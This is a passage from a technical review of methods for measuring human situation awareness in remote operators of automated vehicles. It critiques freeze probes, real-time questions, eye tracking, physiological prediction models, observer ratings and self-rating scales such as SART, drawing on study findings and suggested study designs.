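Most of the evidence for SAGAT comes from Endsley's own 2021 meta-analysis. It measured sensitivity, the share of studies in which the method detected a difference in SA that theory predicted. Sensitivity was 85.5 per cent across 152 studies and did not depend on the field or the participants' experience. It was 94 per cent among the 64 studies that followed the method by stopping the task, analysing the answers by level or question, and using an adequate sample. These figures imply a sensitivity of about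 80 per cent for the other 88 studies, which departed from the method by, for example, asking questions only at the end, stopping just once or twice, or adding up all the answers.

These are good results, but the gap between 80 and 94 per cent doesn't prove that following the procedure makes the questions better. Adequate sample size was one of the criteria, and larger samples detect more differences with any measure. Researchers are also more likely to publish a study that finds what they predicted. Above all, sensitivity doesn't account for false alarms: a measure that found a difference in every study, real or not, would score 100 per cent. The person who compiled the 152 studies also invented the method, but this is less of a concern because the studies come from many teams.

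Evidence on reliability, meaning whether the method gives consistent results, is much weaker. In an early study by Endsley and a colleague, four people's scores were highly consistent across two sets of simulator trials, but the sample was too small to establish reliability. A later review of tools for healthcare staff examined five studies that used SAGAT. Only two reported on reliability, and their results were positive but the evidence was of low quality. In a study of nursing students, the consistency between questions (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

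A low alpha is not necessarily a fault in this kind of test, because an operator can easily see the worker's arm without knowing what is behind the car, or the reverse. Testing the same operators twice on equally difficult scenes would be a better check. A company should do this before using the scores to decide whether individuals are fit to work. A researcher comparing group averages can tolerate more inconsistency in each person's score.

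### Objections and Endsley's replies

One objection is that SAGAT tests memory. With the screens blank, operators can report only what they remember, so someone who saw a van and then forgot it gets the same mark as someone who never saw it. Endsley replies that in her experiments people could answer questions up to five or six minutes into a stop without their memory fading, and that her meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

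This answer is reasonable for pilots who have been flying a mission for some time, but it is less certain to hold for an operator who has seen a street for only five seconds. Operators also have no reason to memorize some information. A remote driver may not remember the exact speed, for example, because it is always on the screen. With methods that leave the displays on, operators get credit for knowing where to look.

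Critics also worry that stopping the task changes how people perform it. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions, they knew there would be no stop. In the rest, they knew there might be one, and half of those missions were stopped. Neither the stops nor the expectation of one significantly changed how many enemies the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down themselves. The pilots said they had not prepared for the questions.

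The experiment had only six pilots, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and the analysis treated the 90 missions as if they were independent. The wider evidence is more convincing. In Endsley's meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any, though participants in some other studies have complained that the stops were disruptive. If the researcher also wants to measure performance, Endsley suggests running half the trials without stops as a precaution.

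These studies do not establish whether a stop changes awareness itself. Sarter and Woods argued in 1995 that the questions act as cues that affect what people recall and how relevant it seems. An operator who is asked what is behind the car may also check the rear camera for the rest of the run. Endsley addresses this by drawing questions from a range wide enough that no one subject stands out. This reduces the problem at later stops, but a question can still prompt the operator's memory as they answer it.

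Another objection is that people can use knowledge that they cannot put into words. An experienced operator might hesitate to send the car forward because something about the worker's posture suggests that the signal is about to change, yet be unable to say what they noticed. Endsley's instruction to guess helps a little, since guesses can draw on knowledge that operators are unsure of. Researchers have to watch what operators do to detect knowledge that guesses don't reveal.

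Mutzenich and colleagues argue that earlier tests of drivers may not measure SA properly because the questions reflect the researcher's own idea of what a driver's awareness consists of. Comparing answers with an accurate record cannot fix this, because whether the questions were worth asking depends on the task analysis behind them.

### Freezing a remote operator's screen

A pilot in a simulator knows that a blank display is part of the experiment, but to a remote operator it looks like a lost video link, which is a real emergency. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists loss of connection among the events that remote drivers may find difficult to react to. An operator who mistakes a stop for a failure may spend the first seconds working out what the car will do without them instead of remembering the street scene. After a dozen stops, an operator may also make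 the opposite mistake and expect questions when the link has actually failed.

The stop should look and sound unlike any fault. For example, all the screens could turn the same bright colour while a tone plays. Practice trials should include both stops and simulated link failures, so that operators learn to tell them apart. The researcher should save what was on the screens when the task stopped.

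The timing rules cause a bigger difficulty. Endsley advises waiting at least three minutes before the first stop so that people can build up a picture of the situation. This suits a remote driver on a long trip or someone monitoring a fleet, but a request for assistance may be over within seconds, and an operator who has just joined a scene has little to recall. The central question of Mutzenich's thesis is how long operators need to build up SA. Stopping every test after three minutes would miss that period, but if every test stopped after five seconds, nearly everyone would look unaware.

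The researcher should therefore vary the time between the operator joining and the stop. The test could use many short scenes that stop 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds after the video appears, in random order, mixed with some that don't stop. The results might show, for example, that most operators know the colour of the light after 5 seconds but need 20 to predict which side the worker will release. A new display that shortened that time could be valuable even if scores after 40 seconds stayed the same.

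Such a test needs a lot of data. If 24 operators each have eight stopped scenes per display, two at each delay, and answer 5 of 15 questions at each stop, each question gets 64 answers per display but only 16 at each delay. Unless the company can find more operators, it would do better to compare two delays than four. It would also need different scenes that suit the same questions, because operators who see the roadworks twice will remember how the worker behaved.

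### Two adapted versions

*Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, by Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues, examines the loss of the operator's view ahead. Three people in Japan each supervised a simulated 16.5-metre ship as it followed a route automatically. Partway along, the screen showing the view ahead failed. The researchers immediately paused the simulation and interviewed the participant about nearby ships and how to get back to the route. The participant then steered by hand and returned the ship to automatic navigation once the view was back. Later the screen failed again, which ended the run, and the researchers interviewed the participant a second time.

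The researchers call this a modified SAGAT, but it shares little with the original beyond the pause. They chose the stopping points in advance and asked the three participants to explain what information they used and what they planned to do. They did not score the answers for accuracy, so the study cannot establish how aware the participants were.

The study does show what its three participants relied on. A licensed ship's officer who had used the simulator hundreds of times spent 92 per cent of the first part looking at the view ahead, on the screen that then failed. The other two spent 30 and 72 per cent. After the first failure, all three looked at the chart more, with the officer going from 3 to 12 per cent. They may have learned a sensible precaution from the failure, or the interview may have drawn their attention to the ship's position. The failure and the questions always came together,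 so the study cannot separate their effects. Its interviews are more useful as raw material for a task analysis, after which a researcher could write questions with checkable answers.

Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023), in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, kept the scored questions but weighted each one by its relevance. They objected that an ordinary SAGAT score can give the colour of a billboard as much weight as what the vehicle in front is doing. From earlier studies they collected 56 pieces of information for a roadworks scene and 62 for an accident. In an online survey, 78 people rated how relevant each was to taking over the car safely. The researchers put the average ratings on a common scale and squared them to obtain the weights. Squaring widens the gaps between items, so one rated 0.9 out of 1 counts more than three times as much as one rated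 0.5.

They then tested 32 drivers in a simulator. The drivers sat in the simulated car and were not remote operators. Each read on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes while the car drove itself, then received a request to take over. Just before the countdown ended, the simulation stopped and the driver answered 21 questions. The driver then took over and drove through the scene. Everyone did this once for the roadworks and once for the accident.

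Weighting raised the average score for the roadworks from 46 to 56 per cent but made no significant difference for the accident. The roadworks score rose because drivers knew more about what the survey had rated as important. They answered 71 per cent of the high-relevance questions correctly, against 14 per cent of the low-relevance ones. The increase therefore doesn't show that weighting measures SA better. Neither the weighted nor the unweighted score correlated with how well drivers took over.

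Schwindt and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions with eight measures of driving, and report seven links. At the roadworks, for example, drivers who knew there was a vehicle behind them took over sooner. But 21 questions and eight measures make 168 possible pairs in each scene, so if the researchers checked them all, about eight pairs would appear linked by chance alone.

The ratings are still useful for choosing questions and interpreting the answers. For remote work, experienced operators should provide them, with separate ratings for assistance and driving. The researcher should fix any weights before the test and also publish the unweighted results for each question, so that readers can check whether the conclusion depends on the weights.

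## Measuring without stopping the task

Researchers cannot blank the screens of an operator who is guiding a real car. Even in a simulator, a pause interrupts the few seconds in which an operator makes sense of a new scene. Researchers can instead question operators while they work, or infer their awareness from eye movements and other bodily signals, from their behaviour, or from how the vehicle moves.

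### Questions with the displays on

The best-known way to ask questions during the task is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s for air traffic controllers. A tone or light signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have attention to spare. The question then appears, and the operator answers with every display still visible. The researcher records how long the operator takes to accept the question, how long they then take to answer it, and whether the answer is right. Researchers interpret a long delay before accepting as a sign of high workload, and a fast, correct answer as a sign of good SA.

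When operators at the roadworks are asked what is behind the car, those who already know answer at once. Those who know which camera to check take a moment longer, and those who have lost track of the scene have to search for the answer. A freeze probe would give the last two groups the same score because it hides the displays. With the displays left on, however, most people can eventually find the answer, so accuracy may be uninformative and the researcher has to rely on response times.

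Response times depend partly on reading speed, and operators can shorten them by guessing. It is best to compare response times from the same people on equally long questions, analyse only the times of correct answers, and also report the number of wrong answers. The right answer can also change before the operator accepts the question. If the operator takes 20 seconds to accept "Which traffic will the worker release next?", the worker may have turned round by then. The software should log when the question appears and score the answer against the situation at that moment.

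In Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, SPAM had a sensitivity of 64 per cent, well below SAGAT's. Six of the 15 studies that used SPAM found that it impaired performance or increased workload, a problem the meta-analysis did not find with SAGAT. However, one study of construction work found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT, so intrusiveness may depend on the task. Endsley also reports that SPAM scores correlate with workload, so a slow answer may mean that the operator is busy rather than unaware. The ready signal is meant to distinguish the two, but an operator can accept a question in a quiet moment and become busy before answering.

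Letting operators postpone questions also biases the sample. Suppose an operator would answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in calm periods and 50 per cent in busy ones, and that 50 questions arrive in each. If the operator answered them all immediately, the score would be 70 per cent. If the operator postponed 40 of the busy-period questions until a calm period, the score would rise to 86 per cent, although the operator would be no more aware than before. A display that left operators enough spare attention to answer at busy times could therefore score lower than a worse display.

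The researcher can limit this bias by letting each question expire after, say, ten seconds, and by reporting how many expired and what was happening at the time. Scores for calm and busy periods should be reported separately. An expired question should not simply count as a wrong answer, because the operator may have known the answer and been right to attend to the car first.

*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) points out that these questions, like freeze probes, can direct people's attention to the information being asked about. With the displays on, an operator who is asked what is behind the car and does not know can check the rear camera at once. The review also notes that experts may have to write questions during the task, which is hard when events are unpredictable. In a simulator, researchers can avoid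 this by writing the questions in advance and having the software trigger them.

Researchers can also build questions into the scenario. For example, a researcher playing a passenger could call the operator from the stopped car and ask why it is not moving. The operator has to understand the scene to answer well, and such calls may already be part of the job. As with any other probe, the researcher should decide the wording and the criteria for a correct answer beforehand.

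### Short questions on a screen

*Toward Measurement of Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirkin, Martelaro and colleagues, 2017) introduces a technique called Daze for people sitting in self-driving cars. It shows them alerts about events on the road as they happen, in the style of apps people already use while driving. The team tried it in a simulator and on real roads.

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the yes-or-no questions that Daze shows on a display beside the steering wheel take less attention than spoken questions, but using such a display can itself reduce situation awareness.

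The format would fit easily into a control room, where operators already answer prompts on a screen. The prompt that the operator in Austin answered wrongly was a yes-or-no question. But this similarity is also a risk, because an operator might mistake a real request for a test question and answer it carelessly. Test questions should therefore have their own window and keys.

Written questions may lose their advantage over spoken ones when the operator is remote. Remote operators take in almost everything through their eyes, often from several screens, so reading a question takes visual attention away from the video. A spoken question may disturb them less, unless they are also talking to a passenger. A company could test this in a small trial by asking the same questions in both forms and comparing how well operators do their main task.

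An operator who monitors vehicles for hours can answer an occasional question. But a request for assistance may last only seconds, and asking "Is a worker directing traffic?" during it would give away what the operator is supposed to notice. For these requests, the best time to ask is probably just after the operator has replied to the car, while it is still passing the cones. Questions at that point would also test whether the operator is still paying attention.

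Guessing also inflates scores. An operator who knows the answer to 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest will get about 80 per cent right. Some questions should be about events that did not happen, to identify operators who always answer "yes".

### Where operators look

An eye tracker records many times a second where a person is looking. Software groups these readings into fixations, periods when the eyes are still and take in detail. The researcher marks areas of interest on the video, such as the worker and the oncoming queue, and calculates how often the operator fixated on each, how long they looked at it in total (the dwell time), and how soon they first looked at it.

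In a 2023 review of physiological measures of SA, Zhang and colleagues found that the number and rate of fixations and the dwell time correlated with direct measures of SA, while blink rate and pupil size did not. But only four of the ten reviewed studies that used SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure.

In a 2024 review of driving studies, Arias-Portela and colleagues linked pupil size to SA but did not state how the studies had measured SA. Pupils also respond to light and mental effort, so a change in their size is hard to interpret.

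It is unclear which gaze pattern indicates good SA. Mutzenich notes that frequent fixations on an important area may indicate that someone has perceived it well, but widely spread fixations may indicate better scanning of the whole scene. Someone who stares at the worker might be reading the gesture carefully or be confused by it. Researchers should specify before the test which pattern would count as better, because otherwise they could interpret almost any result as good SA.

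People can also fixate on an object without perceiving it accurately, which Nguyen and colleagues call the "look but do not see" problem. Even an operator who perceives the worker's arm correctly may misunderstand the signal, so eye tracking mainly provides evidence about Level 1.

An operator's failure to look at something is often more informative than a look. If an operator sends the car forward after six seconds but first looks at the oncoming queue after eight, they probably did not know what was in the queue when they made the decision. They could have noticed movement in their peripheral vision, but not much detail. Time to first look can therefore help explain why a decision went wrong.

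*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* predicts that eye trackers will yield better data in an office than in a moving vehicle, where recordings are noisy. Office lighting is also steadier, and the screens stay in known positions. But Mutzenich notes that some operators have as many as six screens, and a tracker mounted under one may lose track of the operator's eyes when they turn to another. Tracking glasses avoid this problem, although they can be awkward for people who already wear glasses. The researcher must also record what was on each screen, since the worker moves through the picture and the operator may switch cameras.

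### A headset compared with a screen

Mutzenich's thesis includes an experiment that combined eye tracking with a decision task. The 52 participants had UK driving licences and an average age of 45. They watched 60 videos filmed in all directions from the roof of a stationary car, 30 in a virtual reality headset and 30 on a 27-inch screen. They looked around by turning their heads in the headset and by dragging the picture with a mouse on the screen.

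Each video showed a situation that might make an automated car ask for help, such as roadworks, a closed gate or an object in the road. Participants pressed a key to choose whether the car should continue, turn left, turn right or reverse. The research team had started with 90 videos and dropped 22 because the right answer was debatable.

Software faults and storage errors reduced the sample for the analysis of decisions to 47 people. They took an average of 4.65 seconds to decide with the headset and 5.81 seconds with the screen. The probability of a correct decision, estimated with a statistical model, was 96 per cent with the headset and 92 per cent with the screen. Participants felt more present in the scene with the headset but found it more uncomfortable.

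The eye-tracking analysis covered 43 people and left out four others who were missing too much data. Mutzenich divided the panorama into four equal parts and calculated the share of looking time spent on each.

| Part of the scene | Headset | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 84% | 67% |
| Left | 6% | 17% |
| Right | 8% | 11% |
| Behind | 2% | 5% |

Participants looked around less with the headset than with the screen, but decided faster and more accurately. Using widely spread looking as a sign of good SA would therefore have made the screen seem better. Mutzenich suggests that headset users could check the sides with a slight turn of the head and pick up more from peripheral vision, whereas screen users had to drag the picture with a mouse through parts of the scene they did not need.

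The gaze figures are not fully comparable, however. For the screen, Mutzenich calculated where people were looking in the panorama from their eye positions and mouse movements, so errors in this calculation could account for part of the difference. The decision times are also hard to compare because they include the time spent operating the mouse. The experiment supports using the headset for this task, but it does not show that people understood the scenes better with it, since nobody asked them about the scenes. It also compared the headset with a single screen and a mouse, while many operators have a row of screens that show several views at once.

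### Predicting awareness from bodily signals

If signals from the body could predict SA, researchers could track it continuously without asking questions. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested whether they could, with 31 people aged 20 to 38. The study began as a preprint and appeared in a journal in April 2026.

Participants ran a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes, watching dials, managing fuel, responding to radio calls and taking over when the autopilot failed. They wore six sensors, which recorded:

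- electrical activity of the brain (EEG)
- blood oxygen in the front of the brain
- eye movements
- heartbeat
- breathing
- the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating

The simulation stopped 12 times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of SA. The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and averaged them over three consecutive stops to reduce noise.

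They then used LASSO, a statistical method that picks a small set of useful predictors from many candidates, and fitted linear models to predict the scores. To test the models, they divided the data into five parts, built a model on four, and predicted the scores in the fifth. They report accuracy as Q², where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average score every time, and a negative value means worse than that. One version put the signals from all six sensors into a single model, while another made a separate prediction from each sensor and combined the predictions.

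| SA score | Single model, six sensors (Q²) | Combined predictions, six sensors (Q²) | Combined predictions, EEG and eye tracking only (Q²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The researchers also shuffled the SA scores 50 times and repeated the analysis. None of the models trained on shuffled scores did as well as those trained on the real scores, so the signals contain some information about SA. But the predictions are rough. With all six sensors combined, the average error for the total score was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for shuffled scores. The 0.48 error for EEG and eye tracking is probably too low, because the researchers chose those two sensors after seeing how well each had done on the same data.

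The study does not show that the models work for new people. Every participant contributed data to all five parts, so each model was trained on data from the same people whose scores it predicted. Lasting differences between participants could therefore account for some of the models' accuracy. For example, if people with larger pupils scored higher, pupil size would help predict their scores without tracking any change in their awareness. The researchers did leave out whole participants in an internal check when choosing between models, but the reported accuracy comes from the five-part test.

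Averaging over three stops also means that the scores for neighbouring stops share two-thirds of their answers. If one score was in the training data and the other in the test data, the model had already been trained on much of what it was supposed to predict. Shuffling would not reveal this, because it also breaks the link between neighbouring stops. A better test would hold out all the data from several people and predict their scores.

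Smith and colleagues write that the predictions may not yet be useful in operation and that models may have to be fitted to each person. An employer would then need to put every operator through a series of freeze probes first. Time is also a problem in remote assistance, because a request may be over in seconds and Zhang and colleagues found that short tasks do not give heart measures time to settle. EEG is more practical at a desk than in a moving vehicle, but the electrodes in this study took a long time to apply and were sensitive to movement. For now, the method is better suited to laboratory research than to deciding whether an operator is aware enough to take the next request.

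### Ratings by an observer

An expert watching an operator can notice things that a sensor does not record, such as a hurried check of the wrong camera. The best-known tool for rating such observations is the Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating Scale (SABARS), developed for infantry platoon leaders. An observer rates a list of behaviours on a five-point scale.

There is little evidence that observer ratings measure SA. SABARS scores correlated with SAGAT scores in one study in an infantry setting, but its sample of 14 people was too small to establish much. Nguyen and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

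Observers also find SA harder to rate consistently than other skills. Much of the evidence comes from healthcare, where experts rate staff on SA alongside abilities such as teamwork. In a 2013 review, Cooper and colleagues found that observers using a scale for surgeons agreed well on some skills, but their ratings of SA had poor reliability. Observers using a scale for anaesthetists agreed least on SA. This is understandable, because observers have to infer what a surgeon has understood, whereas they can hear a team communicate.

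When *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* appeared in 2021, nobody had used SABARS for driving or for the remote operation of vehicles. This still seems to be true, as reviews of SA measurement published up to 2024 describe the use of SABARS with soldiers, police officers and staff in security operations centres, but not with drivers or remote operators.

According to the 2021 paper, observation is easier in an office than in a car. This is true in practical terms, because the observer can sit nearby, see the same screens and replay the recording. But a remote operator often works alone and says little, so the observer can rate only mouse clicks, camera changes and the final decision. Asking operators to think aloud would give the observer more to rate, but it might slow the operators down or change how they work.

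A company that wants to use observers should write a rating scale for the job, with items specific enough for two people to agree on. "Checks the oncoming lane before sending the car forward" is better than "Maintains good awareness". Two observers should rate the same recordings separately, and the company should check how well they agree on each item. They should also rate the operator before they see the outcome, because an observer who knows that the car met an oncoming van will probably judge the operator's awareness more harshly.

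In the Wiener Fahrprobe, two observers accompany a driver. One rates how well the driver follows traffic rules while the other watches for unexpected events. Researchers have long used the method in ordinary cars, but nobody had adapted it for remote driving by 2021. It takes a lot of staff time because the observers have to watch long enough to see a reasonable number of mistakes.

### Braking, collisions and decision times

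The vehicle and the control desk already log data that researchers can use as indirect evidence of SA. For remote driving, the 2021 paper suggests counting how many skittles the car hits on a test course and how often the driver brakes too abruptly. It counts braking as too abrupt when jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds 9.9 metres per second cubed. At that rate, a driver would go from no braking to full emergency braking in about a second.

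Abrupt braking can have several causes. The driver may have noticed a hazard late, reacted well to a child who ran into the road, or misjudged the pedal because they could not feel the car slow down. Smooth driving does not prove awareness either, since a driver who never notices a cyclist has no reason to brake. Researchers should check the video of each event before counting it as a lapse in SA. In remote assistance, the automation controls the brakes, so researchers can learn even less about the operator from braking.

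Some performance measures reflect SA more directly than others. The 2021 paper describes a study in which people watched video from unmanned aircraft and marked on a map where they thought coloured targets were. The researchers measured how far each mark was from the target's real position. This is almost a probe, because the task itself requires people to report what they know. Similarly, a remote assistance task could have the operator outline the drivable area beside the cones, and the researcher could compare that outline with the measured gap.

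Decision time is easy to record for any request, but it includes the time spent reading the prompt, finding the right camera, deciding and pressing a key. An operator who guesses responds faster than one who checks the oncoming lane twice. In Mutzenich's experiment, participants took longer over dead ends than over construction works, yet chose correctly more often (93 per cent against 86 per cent). Treating fast decisions as a sign of good SA would have led to the conclusion that participants understood the construction works better.

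An operator can make a correct decision with poor SA. Nguyen and colleagues note that an experienced person may perform well despite inadequate awareness, and that a novice may perform badly even when they understand the situation. An operator at the roadworks who always tells the car to wait will rarely cause a crash, whether or not they have seen the worker. To find out whether they have, the researcher has to vary the scene so that waiting is sometimes the wrong choice, for example by having the worker wave the car through while an ambulance queues behind it.

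## Asking operators to rate themselves

Vehicle logs do not record how well an operator thought they understood the worker's signal, so the quickest way to find out is to ask the operator. The best-known questionnaire for this is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor of the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine developed in the late 1980s to help test cockpit designs. Stojmenova Pečečnik and Jakus report in *Translation of Situation Awareness Rating Technique Questionnaire in Slovenian* that the use of SART in car research has grown considerably over the past decade.

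### Ten items and a formula

Operators fill in SART after the task. They rate ten aspects of the situation from 1 (low) to 7 (high), in three groups.

| Group | Item | Meaning of a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on attention (D) | Instability | The situation is likely to change suddenly |
| | Complexity | The situation is complicated |
| | Variability | Many things are changing |
| Supply of attention (S) | Arousal | The operator is alert and ready to act |
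| | Concentration | The operator's thoughts are on the task |
| | Division of attention | The operator's attention is spread widely |
| | Spare mental capacity | The operator could take in more |
| Understanding (U) | Information quantity | The operator received and understood a lot |
| | Information quality | The information was accurate and useful |
| | Familiarity | The operator has experience of such situations |

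*Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, gives the total score as SA = U − (D − S), where U is understanding, D is demand on attention and S is supply of attention. The score therefore falls when a situation demands more attention than the operator can supply. Totals can range from 3 − (21 − 4) = −14 to 21 − (3 − 28) = 46.

In a shorter form, operators rate demand, supply and understanding once each, so the total runs from −5 to 13. Researchers cannot convert scores between the two forms, because the long form has four items for supply but only three each for demand and understanding. Supply therefore accounts for 40 per cent of the long form's range but a third of the short form's.

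Taylor's original paper appeared in AGARD's *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*, the 1990 proceedings of a NATO symposium. Taylor and others interviewed 84 aircrew. Some of the aircrew compared descriptions of flights three at a time and named something important for SA that two flights shared and the third lacked. This produced 44 characteristics, which Taylor reduced to the ten items with the help of statistical analysis.

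Finally, 43 Tornado crew members rated written scenarios on the ten items, on each of the three groups of items as a whole, and on SA itself. Among the pilots, SA ratings correlated at 0.42 with understanding but only 0.04 with demand and 0.08 with supply. Among the navigators, all three were related to SA. Understanding was therefore the only one related to SA for both pilots and navigators, yet it contributes just 30 per cent of the range of the ten-item total. Because the crews were rating imagined situations, these results show what they thought SA involved rather than how aware they were in flight.

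The grouping of the items is also based partly on theory. In the crews' ratings, familiarity grouped with division of attention and spare capacity rather than with the other two understanding items. An operator who knows a street well might rate it as highly familiar even if roadworks had appeared there that morning.

### Why the total can mislead

Suppose two operators have each dealt with a request for help.

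| | Understanding | Demand | Supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 12 | 9 | 16 | 12 − (9 − 16) = 19 |
| Second operator | 6 | 6 | 19 | 6 − (6 − 19) = 19 |

The second operator reports half as much understanding as the first, but also reports an easier scene and more spare attention, so their total scores are the same. A company that looked only at the totals would treat the two operators as equally aware.

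Missing things can even raise an operator's total. An operator who notices the worker, the conflicting red light and the oncoming queue might rate demand at 16, while one who sees only some cones might rate it at 6 and, with the same ratings for everything else, score ten points higher.

The demand and supply ratings also link the total SART score to workload. A difficult task demands attention by definition, and spare mental capacity is close to the opposite of a high workload. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of licensed control room operators who filled in both SART and the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire. Demand and supply fell into the same statistical group as the workload questions about mental demand, time pressure and effort, while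 understanding formed a separate group.

If a new display makes the job easier, demand might fall by three points and spare capacity rise by two. The SART total would then increase by five, even though the operators understood no more than before. Researchers should therefore report the three parts separately and measure workload with its own questionnaire.

### A vest, a car and a drone

An experiment published by Wang and colleagues in October 2026 shows how much the separate parts can reveal. Eighteen students and research staff, aged 24 to 35, monitored a simulated self-driving ground vehicle and a simulated drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones approached theirs. Participants then said how many had approached, from where and in what order. They also filled in SART and NASA-TLX.

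They did this with three interfaces. The first was a set of screens showing four camera views. The second was a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction, with the screens switched off. The third combined the vest and the screens. Everyone completed 18 trials, three with each interface on each platform.

The researchers used ten-point scales instead of the usual seven-point ones, so their totals do not fit the range from −14 to 46 and cannot be compared with those of most other studies. The table gives the mean total, the mean rating per item for each part, and the mean workload.

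| Platform and interface | SART total | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, screens | 21.28 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Ground, vest | 23.69 | 3.46 | 4.56 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Ground, both | 25.45 | 3.70 | 4.72 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens | 15.98 | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest | 21.52 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 21.52 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

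Across the two platforms, SART totals were significantly higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but it was higher for the drone than for the ground vehicle, and SART totals were lower for the drone.

With the screens alone, the total score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the ground vehicle. Higher demand lowered the total by 5.6 points and lower understanding by 2.1, while higher supply raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from participants judging that the drone's surroundings were more complicated. They were right, since the drone's hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions at ground level for the ground vehicle. In all six combinations of platform and interface, participants who reported more workload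 also reported more demand, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

The result for the vest alone is harder to interpret. With the drone, the total was 5.5 points higher when people wore the vest with the screens off than when they used the screens alone. Lower demand accounted for about 3.3 of those points and higher understanding for just under two. The other drones were converging as before, but the participants could no longer see them, and may have found the situation simpler because they knew less about it. This is only a possible explanation, since the differences in demand between the interfaces were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But the improvement in understanding with the vest alone was not significant either. Only the vest and screens together produced significantly higher understanding than the screens alone.

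Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest alone is enough for hazard awareness in this kind of monitoring, but their ratings show only that people felt more aware, less burdened, or both. The participants' descriptions of the hazards could have tested awareness directly, because the simulator had a record of the right answers, but the paper does not report how accurate the descriptions were. Even perfect answers would have covered only the number, direction and order of the hazards. At the roadworks, the operator might learn from a vest that something was coming up behind the car, but not that a worker was waving the car on.

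The study gives a good reason to test the combination of vest and screens in a larger trial with scored questions. People reported a better understanding with it and no significant increase in workload.

### Scales for short requests and quiet shifts

Some other questionnaires follow Endsley's three levels more closely. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes the Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS), designed for military commanders. Four of its statements cover how easily people could identify what mattered, understand it and predict what would happen, and how well they recognised the relevant goals. Four more cover how much mental effort these tasks took, so CARS measures awareness and workload separately. Its ratings run from 1 (ideal) to 4 (worst), the opposite direction to SART's, so researchers can make mistakes when they combine data from the two.

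The Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) adapts CARS for military exercises in the field. Its format is probably a better model than SART's for a single request for assistance, because a question like "How easily could you predict what the worker would do next?" is closer to the operator's job than one about arousal. But Salmon and colleagues found only two validation studies each for CARS and MARS, compared with more than ten for SART, and none of those studies concerned remote operators.

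Long, uneventful monitoring needs a different questionnaire. An operator who is half asleep while several cars drive along empty streets at night could score higher than an attentive operator at the roadworks. Demand might be 3, the minimum, because nothing is changing. Supply could be 13, because alertness and concentration are low but there is plenty of spare capacity, and understanding could be 15, because the streets are familiar. The total would be 25. The attentive operator, with the same understanding, a supply of 20 and a demand of 16, would score 19.

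*The Low-Event Task Subjective Situation Awareness (LETSSA) technique* (Rose, Bearman and Dorrian, 2017) presents a scale for work in which little happens. Rose and colleagues based it on Endsley's three levels and an analysis of what train drivers do, after finding that SART suited long-haul train driving poorly. Of the scales described here, LETSSA is the best starting point for operators who watch a fleet for hours, although a company would have to replace anything specific to trains.

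The evidence for LETSSA is promising but limited. In an initial evaluation by Rose, Bearman and Dorrian, 23 people who had never driven a train completed two simulator sessions. They had little information to support their awareness in the first session and more in the second, and 22 of them rated their awareness higher the second time. But everyone did the sessions in the same order, so practice may also have raised the ratings. The 2017 paper covers 23 novices, probably the same people, and 26 expert freight train drivers. LETSSA scores were related to how well they drove but not significantly related to workload, though a study with only 49 participants could have missed a moderate link.

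### When self-ratings are worth collecting

A self-rating costs almost nothing, does not interrupt the task and can be collected safely from someone working with real vehicles. A company can repeat it every shift, and it needs no ground truth, which is hard to establish on public roads. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) used SART in a simulator study of 30 drivers because stopping the task to ask questions would have been intrusive.

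Drivers in their study completed the questionnaire after each session of about ten minutes, during which they encountered four stopped vehicles. A driver who noticed three of them early and one late had to express this in a single set of ratings. Salmon and colleagues also warn that people tend to forget the periods when their SA was low. This problem is more likely to affect a rating at the end of a whole shift than one after each request.

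Knowing the outcome can distort operators' ratings of themselves, just as it can distort an observer's ratings. In another paper in the AGARD volume, Endsley argues that pilots who do well will probably report good SA, "whether through good SA or good luck". In a simulator, the researcher can end the scene as soon as the operator replies, then ask for the rating. With a real car, the operator may see the outcome before giving the rating, so the researcher should record the outcome and compare only requests with the same outcome.

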